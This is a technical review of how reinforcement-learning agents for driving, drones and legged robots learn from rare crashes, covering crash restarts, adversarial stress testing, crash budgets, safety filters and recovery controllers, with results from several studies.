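In Cart-Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. The ordinary DQN settled at a constant rate of failures. Lipton and colleagues first tried intrinsic fear with a short radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the classifier's output rose above zero only for the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, the output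 was often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent had a signal that it was getting closer to danger. With a radius of 20, the agents with fear did far better than the ordinary ones.

Three Atari games gave less clear results. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent with fear scored more points and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it also scored more but lost lives about as often, perhaps because it took risks that raised its score. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear improved rapidly. This large gain has little to do with forgetting, because the ordinary agent never learned the task. It shows that an early warning can speed up learning, as any additional hint in the reward might.

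The two small environments therefore provide the best evidence that intrinsic fear prevents repeated crashes. Both have simple states, a known solution, and a best policy that can avoid danger almost all the time.

### Why replaying crashes may not be enough

Lipton and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replaying catastrophic states from memory more often, but the agents did no better than an ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone as well as the crash itself. This fits temporal-difference learning, in which a replayed crash corrects the values of earlier states only if the agent also trains on the steps that lead from them to the crash.

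In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) used PPO to train a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the boundary or another vehicle that moved at random. The car earned +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. It still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps, and they suspected that it was forgetting what it had learned. They therefore saved the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward and began some later episodes from these states, so the agent faced these situations again from the start.

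The restarts visibly changed the value function, and the car drove more cautiously, but its average reward per episode did not improve. Extra caution can prevent some crashes and still leave the average unchanged if the car also reaches its target less often. The restarts were also imprecise. The other vehicle moved at random, so episodes started from the same positions could turn out differently, and much of an episode might pass before any danger arose. Ferguson and Law call their implementation naive and think a better version might help.

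Forgetting may not have been the main problem either. The car's observations were so noisy that they sometimes gave only a rough position for the other vehicle. About a billion more steps raised the car's average reward from roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which suggests it was still learning the task.

A much larger experiment had a similar result. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a driving policy already trained on 100 billion steps of self-play and compared several ways to use another billion. One method restarted the simulation 0.8 seconds before a failure and continued ordinary PPO from there. On 1,000 test scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles, the resulting policy scored 58.5 out of 100, compared with 58.7 for the same amount of ordinary training and 58.5 for no further training. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, restarts scored 68.3 and ordinary training 68.2.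 In most failures, the car hesitated until time ran out, and 0.8 seconds is too short to change that. Restarting earlier and also changing the car's driving style gave much better results.

### Do large driving policies still forget?

The Pong agent and the DQNs were small by current standards. *CounterPlay* comes closer to a test at modern scale, because Wei and colleagues checked which scenes the policy could still complete after a billion steps of ordinary self-play. They ran each of the 1,000 scenes with eight kinds of simulated traffic, for 8,000 trials per set.

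| | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed before the extra training | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| Of these, still completed afterwards | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Lost, as a share of all trials (arithmetic) | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Newly completed, as a share of all trials (arithmetic) | 2.8% | 2.5% |

The policy kept nearly everything it could do, but in the interactive scenes it lost almost as many successes as it gained, which a single average score would have hidden. A lost success can be a crash or a car that now waits too long. Collisions where the policy was at fault fell from 3.75% to 2.17% of the interactive trials, so the extra training reduced crashes overall, although it may have brought some individual ones back. Some of the losses may also be due to chance, if the simulated traffic varies between runs.

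Self-play on this scale may protect against forgetting because crashes never fully disappear from the data. At Gigaflow's speed, training would still produce more than one collision per second even if only one step in a million ended in a collision. Random actions and varied collision penalties also keep some of the traffic dangerous no matter how good the policy becomes. Wei and colleagues used a low learning rate and reduced it during the run, which limits how far the network can drift. None of these explanations has been tested separately.

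Self-play can also leave an agent with manoeuvres it never learned properly, and the resulting crashes can look like forgetting. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that policies trained on short Waymo scenes collide more often. The likely reason it gives is that vehicles in these scenes seldom get in each other's way, so the agent only occasionally practises the difficult cases.

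Research on language models provides indirect evidence about on-policy training, in which the agent learns from data that its current policy has just produced. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning damaged earlier abilities less than training on fixed examples did, in both language models and simulated robots. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this advantage in language models mainly to the on-policy data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes that reinforcement learning generally protects earlier abilities. It found catastrophic forgetting with every reinforcement learning method it tested when models that process images and text were trained on a series of new tasks.

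Even where on-policy data protects against forgetting, it may not protect what a policy has learned about crashes, because it keeps the policy close to its current behaviour only in situations it still encounters. A car that no longer enters bends too fast produces no data about what to do during a skid. Researchers could measure this forgetting directly by saving a set of dangerous states early in training and tracking the probability of the fatal action in each, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong. Completion and collision rates change only once the car gets into such a state again.

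## How can training include more of the rare crashes that matter?

An agent that drives well produces very little data about crashes. Gigaflow computes each update from a batch of 256,000 steps. If a trained car crashed once in a million steps, only about one batch in four would contain a crash. To include more crashes, engineers can discard some of the ordinary data, start episodes close to danger, or make the surrounding traffic more dangerous. These methods can also change how common danger appears to the agent.

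### Discarding what the agent already predicted

The simplest remedy leaves the simulation alone and changes which steps the agent trains on. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their version *advantage filtering*. After each round of simulation, the program does the following:

1. It estimates the advantage of every action in the round.
2. It finds the largest advantage, ignoring the sign, and updates a running average in which the newest value counts for 25%.
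3. It discards every step whose advantage, again ignoring the sign, is below 1% of that average.
4. It trains the networks with PPO on the steps that remain.

The filter discards about 80% of all steps over the whole run, and more than 90% early on. Training speeds up from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second because the program skips updates that would hardly have changed the networks. A batch of 256,000 steps is drawn from about 1.3 million simulated steps, so a car that crashes once in a million steps would contribute more than one crash to the average batch. The team's experiments also suggest that filtering makes the trained policies more robust.

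Crashes that the value function did not predict pass the filter easily. In the earlier example of a road with an exit before the wall, the filter would keep the missed exit but discard the unavoidable impact that followed, because the value function would already have fully predicted it. The filter also keeps outcomes that are better than predicted, such as the rare occasion when a reckless car brakes in time.

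However, the filter can only select from what the simulator has produced. If no simulated car has ever met a vehicle coming the wrong way round a blind bend, discarding uneventful steps won't teach the agent about that situation.

### Restarting shortly before a crash

A simulator can return to any moment it has recorded, so it can make the agent face the same danger repeatedly. The program keeps the last few seconds of each trip in memory. When a car crashes, the program saves a state from before the impact, including the position, speed and heading of every vehicle. It then starts some later episodes from these saved states and the rest in the usual way.

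How far back the program goes determines what the agent can practise. A car driving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and able to brake at no more than 6 m/s², needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.25 seconds, so the agent can practise stopping in time only if the program goes back at least 1.25 seconds before the crash.

| Restart before impact | Distance left | What braking can achieve |
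|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7.5 m | full braking still ends in a collision at 11.6 m/s |
| 1 second | 15 m | full braking still ends in a collision at 6.7 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | braking at 3.75 m/s² is enough |
| 5 seconds | 75 m | braking at 1.5 m/s² is enough |

In the first two rows, only swerving can prevent the collision, so late restarts train emergency manoeuvres. Restarting earlier lets the agent practise prevention, such as slowing gently or changing lanes. An agent that only practises the last half second might become good at swerving without learning to leave more distance.

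The program can also vary the saved state. If the car is 15 metres from the lorry and its speed is lowered from 15 to 12 metres per second, it can brake to a stop in 12 metres and avoid the collision. Turning the car a few degrees towards a free lane makes swerving easier. One recorded crash can supply many exercises of different difficulty, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a single escape.

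After an early restart, the crash may not happen again because the other drivers may act differently. Restarts alone brought no improvement in the two driving experiments described earlier, Ferguson and Law's and *CounterPlay*.

Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, calculated which part of an accident is worth practising. They replayed each simulated accident in a second simulator, where a collision-avoidance algorithm acted as the expert. The useful period begins when the expert first detects the approaching conflict and ends at the last state from which it can still avoid the collision. The expert then generates many safe paths from this period, and a neural network learns to imitate the steering along them, so the car doesn't have to discover the escape by trial and error. However, the end of the period depends on the expert's skill, and a better driver might still avoid the collision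 where the algorithm can't.

In *Concept-Modulated Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rapid Generalization*, Ketz and Pilly (2022) generated variations of a scene without returning to the original simulator. They trained a network, called a world model, to predict the next camera image and reward from the car's recent experience and its action. The car's training had never included a stationary vehicle just 10 metres ahead, and the car often hit one. The researchers recorded one episode of this situation at each of five starting points, used the world model to generate possible continuations, and trained the car on them.

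The best version of the car then avoided the obstacle more often, including at five starting points for which it had no recording. When the obstacle was only 5 metres away, the improvement held at the recorded starting points but was no longer clear at the others. The team also tried imagined driving based on ordinary trips, but this didn't clearly help the car reach its destination. The benefit therefore seems to have come from practising a particular failure, and it faded as the situation became less like the recording.

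### Opponents that cause crashes

Restarts depend on crashes that have already happened. To find new ones, developers can train other simulated road users to cause them. The learning method stays the same, but these road users are rewarded when the car under test crashes.

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) describes two early examples of this approach, called *adaptive stress testing*. In 2018, Koren and colleagues searched for ways a simple automated car could hit pedestrians on a crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions more efficiently than a tree search through possible movements. A year later, Corso and colleagues directed the search towards collisions that were the car's fault under a formal set of traffic rules. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the search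 for finding failures unlike the earlier ones, because an opponent that can reliably cause one kind of crash otherwise gains little from looking for others.

An opponent that earns a reward only for crashes may simply learn to ram the car. The designer can discourage this by charging the opponent for behaviour that is rare in normal traffic:

opponent's return = (1 for a crash) + c·Σ log p(action)

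Here p is the probability of each action in normal traffic, and the constant c sets the size of the penalty for unlikely actions. Suppose c is 0.1 and only one action in the sequence is unusual. The penalty is 0.23 for an action that normal drivers take one time in ten, and 1.38 for one they take once in a million times, which is more than the reward for the crash. The opponent therefore looks for crashes that could plausibly happen.

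Even plausible crashes become far too frequent in such a simulator. To estimate how often the car would crash in normal traffic, the program can correct for this with *importance sampling*. It multiplies each result by the probability of the events in normal traffic, divided by their probability in the simulator. Nishiyama and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method to generate tests with more accidents.

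For example, suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters another driver cuts in without looking, that the simulator raises this to one in ten, and that a fifth of these cases end in a crash. In 1,000 simulated encounters, there are about 100 such manoeuvres and 20 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/10) = 0.001, so the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 50,000 encounters, which is correct. At the real frequency of cut-ins, the simulator would have needed about a million encounters to produce 20 crashes. The designer has to know that frequency to make the correction, and any error in it carries over to the estimated crash rate.

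A program can apply the same weights to training updates. Crashes then appear in every batch rather than only occasionally, which makes learning steadier, but each one counts for only a thousandth as much. On average, crashes have the same influence as in normal traffic. A designer who wants them to have more influence can increase the collision penalty, or drop the weights and accept that the agent will learn from unusually dangerous traffic.

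Other road users can also cause trouble unintentionally. In Gigaflow, up to 5% of cars are occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The other cars cannot identify them, so they have to allow for any car stopping suddenly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues exclude the altered cars' trips from training, presumably so the policy does not learn from actions forced on it.

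Nishiyama and colleagues trained many policies that could cross an intersection, selected 50 that drove in very different ways, and used them as the other drivers around the car under test. These 50 caused 388 collisions in 30,000 tests, compared with 123 for a set of 50 policies that drove alike. Each policy completed most of its own trips without a collision, so many of the extra collisions probably came from unfamiliar driving styles rather than deliberate attacks.

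### Crashes that no driver could avoid

When no action can prevent a crash, as after the missed exit, every action has an advantage of zero. In a normal episode, the agent can still learn to stay out of the trap, but an episode that starts inside it has no earlier states to learn from and mostly wastes computing time. (An exception is a penalty that grows with speed, which can still teach the car to brake before it hits something.)

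Nishiyama and colleagues developed a counterfactual test to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. The car under test followed a hand-written program that adjusted its speed to the traffic ahead. After each collision, the researchers rewound the simulation by two seconds, which they took as the minimum reaction time, and tried to prevent the crash in two ways:

- They changed three of the program's settings, which control how hard it brakes and how wide an area it watches, and tried up to 100 combinations.
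- If none of these worked, they handed the car to an agent trained only to avoid collisions. At each step, this agent compared 30 random actions and chose the one with the lowest predicted chance of a crash.

The other cars kept running their own policies instead of replaying their recorded movements, so they could respond to what the car did differently. Each row of the table covers 15,000 tests.

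| Scene and surrounding drivers | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safety agent | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across, similar drivers | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across, varied drivers | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side, similar drivers | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side, varied drivers | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

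One avoidable collision happened because the program monitored too narrow an area. When the car in front stopped in the middle of a turn, the program braked, but once the stopped car was outside that area, it accelerated again and hit the car. A wider area would have prevented the crash, although it might have caused unnecessary braking elsewhere. Some of the unavoidable collisions happened because another car left its course and drove at the car under test.

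The last column shows only that these two methods failed. A more skilful driver might have avoided some of the crashes, and rewinding further would probably have made more of them avoidable. The cars also drove at no more than 2 metres per second, so the proportions are weak evidence about normal traffic. For training, it would make sense to run a similar test on saved crashes and restart from an earlier point when a crash seems unavoidable. The agent's repeated failure does not prove that there is no solution. In the robot parkour experiments, robots that started with solid boxes never learned to climb them, even though climbing was possible.

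Once a policy drives very well, most of its remaining crashes are unavoidable. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings and examined all 187 collisions. They attributed 55.6% to other vehicles that made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving straight into the car. In another 41.7%, the scene began with the car already in a collision, usually with a pedestrian. Only five collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers judged their own policy, so an independent count might differ, but most of the 187 scenes would clearly have been useless for further training. They also warn that a policy could avoid the pedestrians who dart into the road in CARLA only by overfitting drastically to that type of scene.

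### Starting after the impact

Most simulators stop at the crash or ignore its physical effects, so an agent never learns what to do afterwards. *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) started training after the crash to teach a soft drone to recover from flying into a wall. The 371-gram drone has a flexible ring that bends on impact and springs back. The drone survives the collision undamaged, but its autopilot often loses control.

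The autopilot, an open-source program called PX4, rejects velocity measurements that differ too much from its estimate. This normally protects it from faulty readings. But in a collision at 5 metres per second, the drone's velocity reverses within tens of milliseconds, and PX4 rejects correct measurements for at least a second. In one trial, the drone bounced back at more than 4 metres per second while the autopilot's velocity estimate stayed near zero.

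Hermeler and colleagues recorded real impacts instead of simulating them. They flew their drone into a wall 47 times and logged its position, orientation, velocity and rotation every 10 milliseconds between 30 and 300 milliseconds after contact. This gave them 1,306 starting states, and 70% of the training episodes began from one of them. The other 30% began from artificial states that included even more extreme tilts and rotation. Gandhi and colleagues needed 11,500 real crashes to teach their drone to avoid obstacles. For Hermeler and colleagues, 47 were enough because the crashes only provided starting states, and the simulator generated the flight that followed.

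The policy is a small network with 6,916 adjustable numbers and an internal memory. It receives the measured acceleration and rotation, the direction of gravity and its own previous action. It does not receive estimates of position, velocity, height or heading, because these are unreliable after an impact. It controls the total thrust and the speed of rotation. The reward is up to 5.5 per step and is higher when the drone is level and moves little. A crash or an escape through the ceiling subtracts 50 and ends the episode. The policy acts 100 times a second, so a drone that hovers perfectly collects 50 in less than a tenth of a second. An early crash therefore reduces the total reward mainly by ending the episode, not through the 50-point penalty.

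On the real drone, the policy takes over at the moment of impact. After 0.3 seconds, the program resets the estimates of position and velocity, then returns control to PX4 once the drone is nearly level and the new estimates agree with the measurements. A recovery counted as successful if the drone reached a set point away from the wall within ten seconds and stayed there for one second.

| Impact speed | REFLEX | PX4 alone |
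|---|---|---|
| about 3 m/s | 9 of 11 | 10 of 15 |
| about 5 m/s | 19 of 22 | 1 of 14 |
| about 6 m/s | 2 of 2 | not tested |

At 5 metres per second, the drone made the last 15 recoveries without landing. It typically returned control to PX4 0.74 seconds after impact and stayed within about 2.5 metres of the wall. Ten of the 14 drones that flew with PX4 alone ended up in a safety net 7.5 metres from the wall. The difference at 3 metres per second is too small to mean much with so few trials.

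All three failures at 5 metres per second happened after the policy had returned control, when the velocity estimate was still wrong or had become wrong again. In one case, PX4 steered the drone back towards the wall. Resetting the estimate may also explain much of the success, because PX4 had originally failed due to the wrong estimate. Hermeler and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller with the same reset might do as well as the learned policy. They did not train a policy without the measured states, so the experiment does not show that real impacts make better starting points than artificial ones. It tested only nearly head-on collisions with one flat wall, in a room where cameras tracked the drone and its position triggered the recovery.

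### Practising on a floor that gives way

A robot in a damaged building may step on a floor that looks solid but collapses under its weight. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*, Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2W, a four-legged robot with wheels for feet, to keep its balance and back away when this happens. The robot has no camera input, so it has to recognise the collapse from the movement of its joints and body.

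Training runs thousands of robots at once, and on solid ground they can all share one simulated floor without touching each other. But if the floor can collapse, one robot can fall into a hole that another has made. This affected about 28% of the episodes that reached the danger area when two robots shared a floor, and over 90% when 32 or more did. The trained policies' success rate was about 70% with separate floors and about 35% with shared ones.

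Giving every robot its own floor made of small blocks uses too much memory. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore cut an opening in a simulated floor that all the robots share, and had the program calculate the upward force that an intact surface would exert on each wheel. The program records whether each robot's floor has collapsed, and removes the force for that robot when it has. With this method, one graphics processor can simulate over 100 times as many robots as with fine blocks, and training takes about one seventieth of the time.

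Every episode sends the robot towards the opening, so it experiences collapses far more often than a robot would in normal use. The floor fails in one of three ways: it gives way shortly after contact, sinks gradually under the load, or pushes the wheels sideways before it disappears. For the next one to three seconds, the robot has to stay upright while still under a command to drive forward or stop. Then it receives a command to reverse.

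Policies trained on all three kinds of collapse retreated successfully in about 90% of simulated trials with each kind. When the researchers left one kind out of training, the success rate for that kind dropped to about 40% or less, and to below 10% when the missing kind was sudden collapse. Success with the other two kinds hardly changed. Practice on a sinking floor therefore did little to prepare the robot for a sudden collapse.

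The direction of travel mattered as much. In simulation, policies that had encountered collapses only while driving forward succeeded in over 85% of trials for every forward approach, straight or turning, but in under 20% for every backward approach. Policies trained only on backward approaches showed the opposite pattern, succeeding about 75% of the time in their own direction. Policies trained on both could retreat from either, but their success rate in each direction was more than 10 percentage points below that of the policies that specialised in it. Broader practice therefore made the robot somewhat less reliable in the most common case.

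The researchers tested five forward-trained policies on the real robot, using four artificial floors with 25 trials per floor. They covered a 40-centimetre gap with a sponge sheet that gave way at once or a rubber sheet that sank, or filled it with loose wooden blocks or plastic balls. On average, the policies succeeded in more than 80% of trials with the sponge, rubber and balls, and did worst with the blocks. The researchers also tested a policy trained only on solid ground, combined with a collapse detector that triggered a retreat. It almost never succeeded on the sponge or rubber, and succeeded in about half the trials or fewer on the other two floors.

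In simulation, the detector could only make the order to retreat come earlier, yet the robots that relied on it still fell in more than 80% of trials. They probably fell because they had never practised keeping their balance with a wheel unsupported. A detector might work well with a policy that had practised on collapsing floors, so the comparison does not show that a separate detector is a bad idea.

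### What over-sampling danger costs

Starting more episodes near danger needn't distort the agent's forecasts if the agent can observe everything that matters. A skid then has the same chance of ending in a crash however often the agent practises skids. If part of the danger is hidden, the extra dangerous starts can distort the forecasts.

Suppose a wall hides a side road, and in one approach out of 1,000 another car shoots out and causes a crash. In a crash, the agent loses the goal reward of 1 and receives a penalty of 0.75, for a total loss of 1.75. Slowing down prevents the crash but reduces the reward by 0.05 because of the delay. In normal traffic, slowing down avoids an average loss of only 0.001 × 1.75 = 0.00175, so the agent earns more by driving on. If 5% of its training approaches are instead restarts from recorded crashes, with the hidden car already on its way, slowing down avoids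 an average loss of about 0.09. This is more than the 0.05 lost to delay, so the agent learns to slow down at every such wall, because all the approaches look the same to it.

This extra caution may be welcome if the collision penalty is too low, as Knox and colleagues found in published reward functions. But the amount of caution then depends on how many restarts the program uses, and a higher penalty would have the same effect while making the choice explicit. Gigaflow's random braking also makes the traffic seem more dangerous than it is. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do this on purpose, because they want a driver that does not rely on others to behave sensibly.

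Advantage filtering could cause a similar but much smaller distortion. Suppose a state leads to a crash worth −1 once in 1,000 visits, so its correct value is −0.001, and the filter discards advantages smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. If the agent's estimate starts at the correct value, the 999 uneventful visits each have an advantage of 0.001 and are discarded, while the crash is kept and lowers the estimate. Once the estimate reaches −0.01, the uneventful visits pass the filter again and keep it from falling further. The agent would then overestimate the risk tenfold, but its estimate would be off by less than 0.01.

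The robot on the collapsing floor was sometimes too cautious, retreating from solid ground that it had mistaken for a collapse. This happened in at most 10% of simulated trials on each type of terrain, but on steps leading down, it was more common than falling. Kadokawa and colleagues suggest that rolling off a step closely resembles losing support, and recommend adding terrain sensors where such steps are common. The training schedule may also contribute. If nearly every episode leads to a collapse, a sudden drop is much more likely to mean danger in training than in an ordinary building. Training with fewer collapses would test this, though the robot might then react too late to real ones.

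The drone's recovery policy cannot make ordinary flight more cautious, because it runs only after a collision triggers it. PX4 flies the drone the rest of the time and is not trained on the 47 crashes. This separation depends on a reliable trigger. In the experiments, the tracking system triggered the policy when it detected that the drone had reached the wall. Outside the laboratory, the drone would have to detect the impact with its own sensors, and a false alarm would briefly leave it flying without position control.

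## How can crashes be limited during training without losing what they teach?

Engineers sometimes need to limit crashes, most obviously when a robot trained in a simulator continues learning on its physical body. One simulated four-legged robot fell more than 17,000 times while learning to walk with ordinary PPO, and no real robot would survive that many falls. Limiting crashes can also help in a simulator that ends the episode at a crash, because it lets an untrained agent get past the first second of an attempt.

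Most of the methods below replace some crashes with another source of knowledge, such as a rule about distances and speeds, a second controller, a human supervisor or a learned model of the machine's motion. A crash budget is the exception. It can't prevent the first crashes because it adds no knowledge of danger.

### A budget for crashes

A fixed collision penalty sets the price of a crash and leaves the number of crashes open. *Constrained reinforcement learning* sets a limit on the number instead:

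maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the average return of policy π, J_c is its average cost per episode, and d is the budget. If each crash costs 1 and d is 0.1, the policy is allowed at most one crash per ten episodes on average.

A common way to solve this problem is to train the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, and to adjust λ, called the *multiplier*, after each round of training:

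λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

The step size η determines how quickly λ changes. (This λ is unrelated to the one in advantage estimation.) Suppose η is 0.5, the budget is 0.1, and the agent crashes in 90% of its episodes. The penalty per crash rises by 0.4 each round and reaches 4 after ten rounds if the agent doesn't improve. Once the crash rate falls to 6%, the penalty shrinks by 0.02 per round. Ideally, it settles at the value that just keeps the agent within its budget, so the designer doesn't have to guess that value.

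The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget. At the start, the agent in the example crashes nine times as often as the budget allows, and a single round can contain thousands of episodes. The budget therefore limits the crash rate of the final policy more than it limits the number of crashes during training.

In *Reinforced Imitation* (2018), Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues used a crash budget to train a simulated wheeled robot to reach a target without a map, using only a laser scanner and the target's relative position. At each update, their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), looks for a better policy close to the current one that should also stay within the budget, rather than slowly adjusting a multiplier. Each time step in a crash counted as 1 toward the budget, and a crash lasted about four steps, so a budget of 0.4 per episode allowed about one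 crash every ten episodes. The team chose 0.4 after trying values between 0 and 0.6 in a simple environment, so the budget needed tuning too.

They compared this with two fixed penalties. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot reached its target about as often as with the budget but crashed considerably more. With a penalty of 1, it crashed about as rarely as with the budget but reached the target less often. The budget did better in this comparison, but the published training curves show only the best run for methods that the team trained several times.

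The crash limit also caused a problem like that of the frozen cars described earlier. The robots had learned to imitate a conventional route planner, so they could already reach many targets. When reinforcement learning began, they crashed far more often than the limit allowed. CPO reduced the crashes first, and the robots partly unlearned how to reach the target before they recovered. A robot that started without demonstrations and received a reward only at the target mostly learned to avoid collisions and seldom arrived. Ten demonstrations were enough to prevent this.

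A limit on the average crash cost does little to rule out the worst cases. Over 100 episodes, ten episodes with one crash each use as much of the budget as a single episode with ten crashes. A car could also crash at every blind bend and stay within its budget if blind bends are rare in training. If every crash has a cost of 1, a scraped bumper counts as much as a head-on collision.

The agent may still exceed its budget. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots using CPO and a version of PPO with a multiplier, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both methods kept to the limit on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that can easily avoid falls. On two four-legged robots, Ant and a model of the commercial Unitree Go1, falls reached up to 19 times the limit. With CPO, the Go1 ended up falling 0.96 times per episode. These methods can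 only penalise falls, and a robot that hasn't yet learned to stay upright can't respond to a higher penalty.

### A filter on every action

A *safety filter* checks each action before the machine carries it out. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. The filter then enforces

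rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

where k is a constant. The robot may approach the obstacle, but only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. With k at 2 per second, it may approach at up to 2 metres per second from one metre away and at 0.2 metres per second from ten centimetres away. When it touches the obstacle, it may not move any closer.

The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the filter as finding the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose the robot is one metre from the obstacle, and the policy proposes moving towards it at 3 metres per second and sideways at 1 metre per second. The filter reduces the approach speed to 2 metres per second and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. The policy therefore keeps most of its freedom to explore.

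The filter's guarantee depends on its model of the machine. The rule above assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. With k at 2, the rule would let a car drive at 15 metres per second just 7.5 metres from a lorry, even though the car in the earlier braking example needed 18.75 metres to stop. For a car, the designer would have to include the braking distance in h.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used the filter only during training in a simulator, so that the policy would learn enough from it to do without it afterwards. On a physical humanoid robot, a filter would depend on noisy estimates of the robot's position and use some of its limited computing power. They also proved that for a machine whose velocity can change instantly, the rule remains approximately valid in a simulator that advances in small steps, and that the error vanishes as the steps get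 shorter.

Filtering alone does not train the policy to follow the rule. In the earlier example of the road to the wall, a filter could change "drive forward" to "stop" in the last state before the wall. The agent would then stop and receive a reward of 0 whichever action it chose there, so it would not learn to prefer stopping. Once the filter is removed, the agent may well drive into the wall.

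Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for needing the filter:

safety reward = −x − (1 − e^(−c²/σ²))

In this formula, x is the amount by which the proposed action breaks the rule, c is the size of the filter's correction, and σ sets the scale. An action that needs no correction receives no penalty. In a simple navigation task, the team set σ to 0.5 and multiplied the safety reward by 100. An action that broke the rule by 0.5 and needed a correction of 0.5 therefore received a penalty of about 113, while a step straight towards the goal received a reward of at most 20. The agent receives the penalty without colliding, and the size of the penalty reflects how wrong the action was.

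The team trained agents in a flat world with randomly placed obstacles and tested them in 1,000 new layouts. The table shows how often they reached the goal.

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

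Agents that had trained with only the filter did worse without it than agents that had trained with no protection. The filtered agents had presumably learned to rely on its corrections, while the unprotected agents had learned something from their collisions.

Nearly all of the success came from the safety reward. Adding the filter raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference too small to be clear from 1,000 tests. When the team added random disturbances to the agents' movements, the rate was 91.7% with the filter and 87.6% without it, so the combination may work better when a machine moves unpredictably. The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when it prevented violations and the agents learned faster.

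Training for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, used two barriers. One measured the distance from the robot's body to the nearest obstacle, and the other measured the distance from its swinging foot to the front of the next step. On the physical robot, with no filter running, the policy slowed down or changed direction when an operator's command would have sent it into an obstacle. It also climbed steps up to 30 centimetres high without a camera view of them, while a policy trained without the barriers caught its feet and stumbled.

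These robot tests are demonstrations, without success rates over repeated trials. The stair comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filter, because Yang and colleagues also adjusted the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty for the force on the swinging foot.

### A controller that takes over

A filter corrects one action at a time, but a robot that is already tipping over may need a sequence of corrections, which a *recovery policy* can provide. Daneshmand and colleagues define a safe region by how far the robot's height and tilt differ from upright standing. The agent controls the robot inside this region. When the robot leaves it, a separately trained policy takes over and tries to bring the robot back upright. The region starts small and grows during training, so the agent gradually has to handle more difficult positions itself.

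This arrangement complicates learning, because two controllers now produce the data. If the agent leans too far and the recovery policy saves the robot, an ordinary PPO update could treat the rescue as the agent's own work. Daneshmand and colleagues use only the steps inside the safe region to adjust the policy:

g = average over steps inside the region of ∇log π(a|s) · Â

The advantage Â still includes everything that happened during the rescue. Since the recovery policy doesn't change during training, the agent can treat it as part of its environment, like gravity. The team proves that this restriction removes the bias caused by crediting the agent with the rescuer's actions. The proof covers the underlying gradient, but the full program still uses PPO's usual approximations.

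The agent also has a reason to avoid being rescued. It earns no task reward while the recovery policy is in control, so after a successful rescue lasting n steps, the value of the state where the rescue began is

V(start of rescue) = γⁿ·V(end of rescue)

If a rescue takes 50 steps and ends in a state with a value of 1, a discount of 0.99 reduces the value at the start of the rescue to 0.61, a loss of 0.39 even though the agent didn't fall. If the rescue fails, the value at the start is the discounted penalty for the fall.

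The agent also learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful rescues. The team calls the complete method SafeExplorer. Each entry in the table is the number of falls during a full training run, averaged over ten runs.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO with a budget | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a budget | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
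| SafeExplorer, recovery policy already available | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including training of the recovery policy (arithmetic) | about 180 | about 19,000 | about 6,200 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 compared with unprotected PPO, and its final rewards were at least comparable. But the recovery policy also fell while it was learning. When Daneshmand and colleagues counted those falls against a single training run, the reductions shrank to factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. Most of the falls therefore happened during the recovery policy's training.

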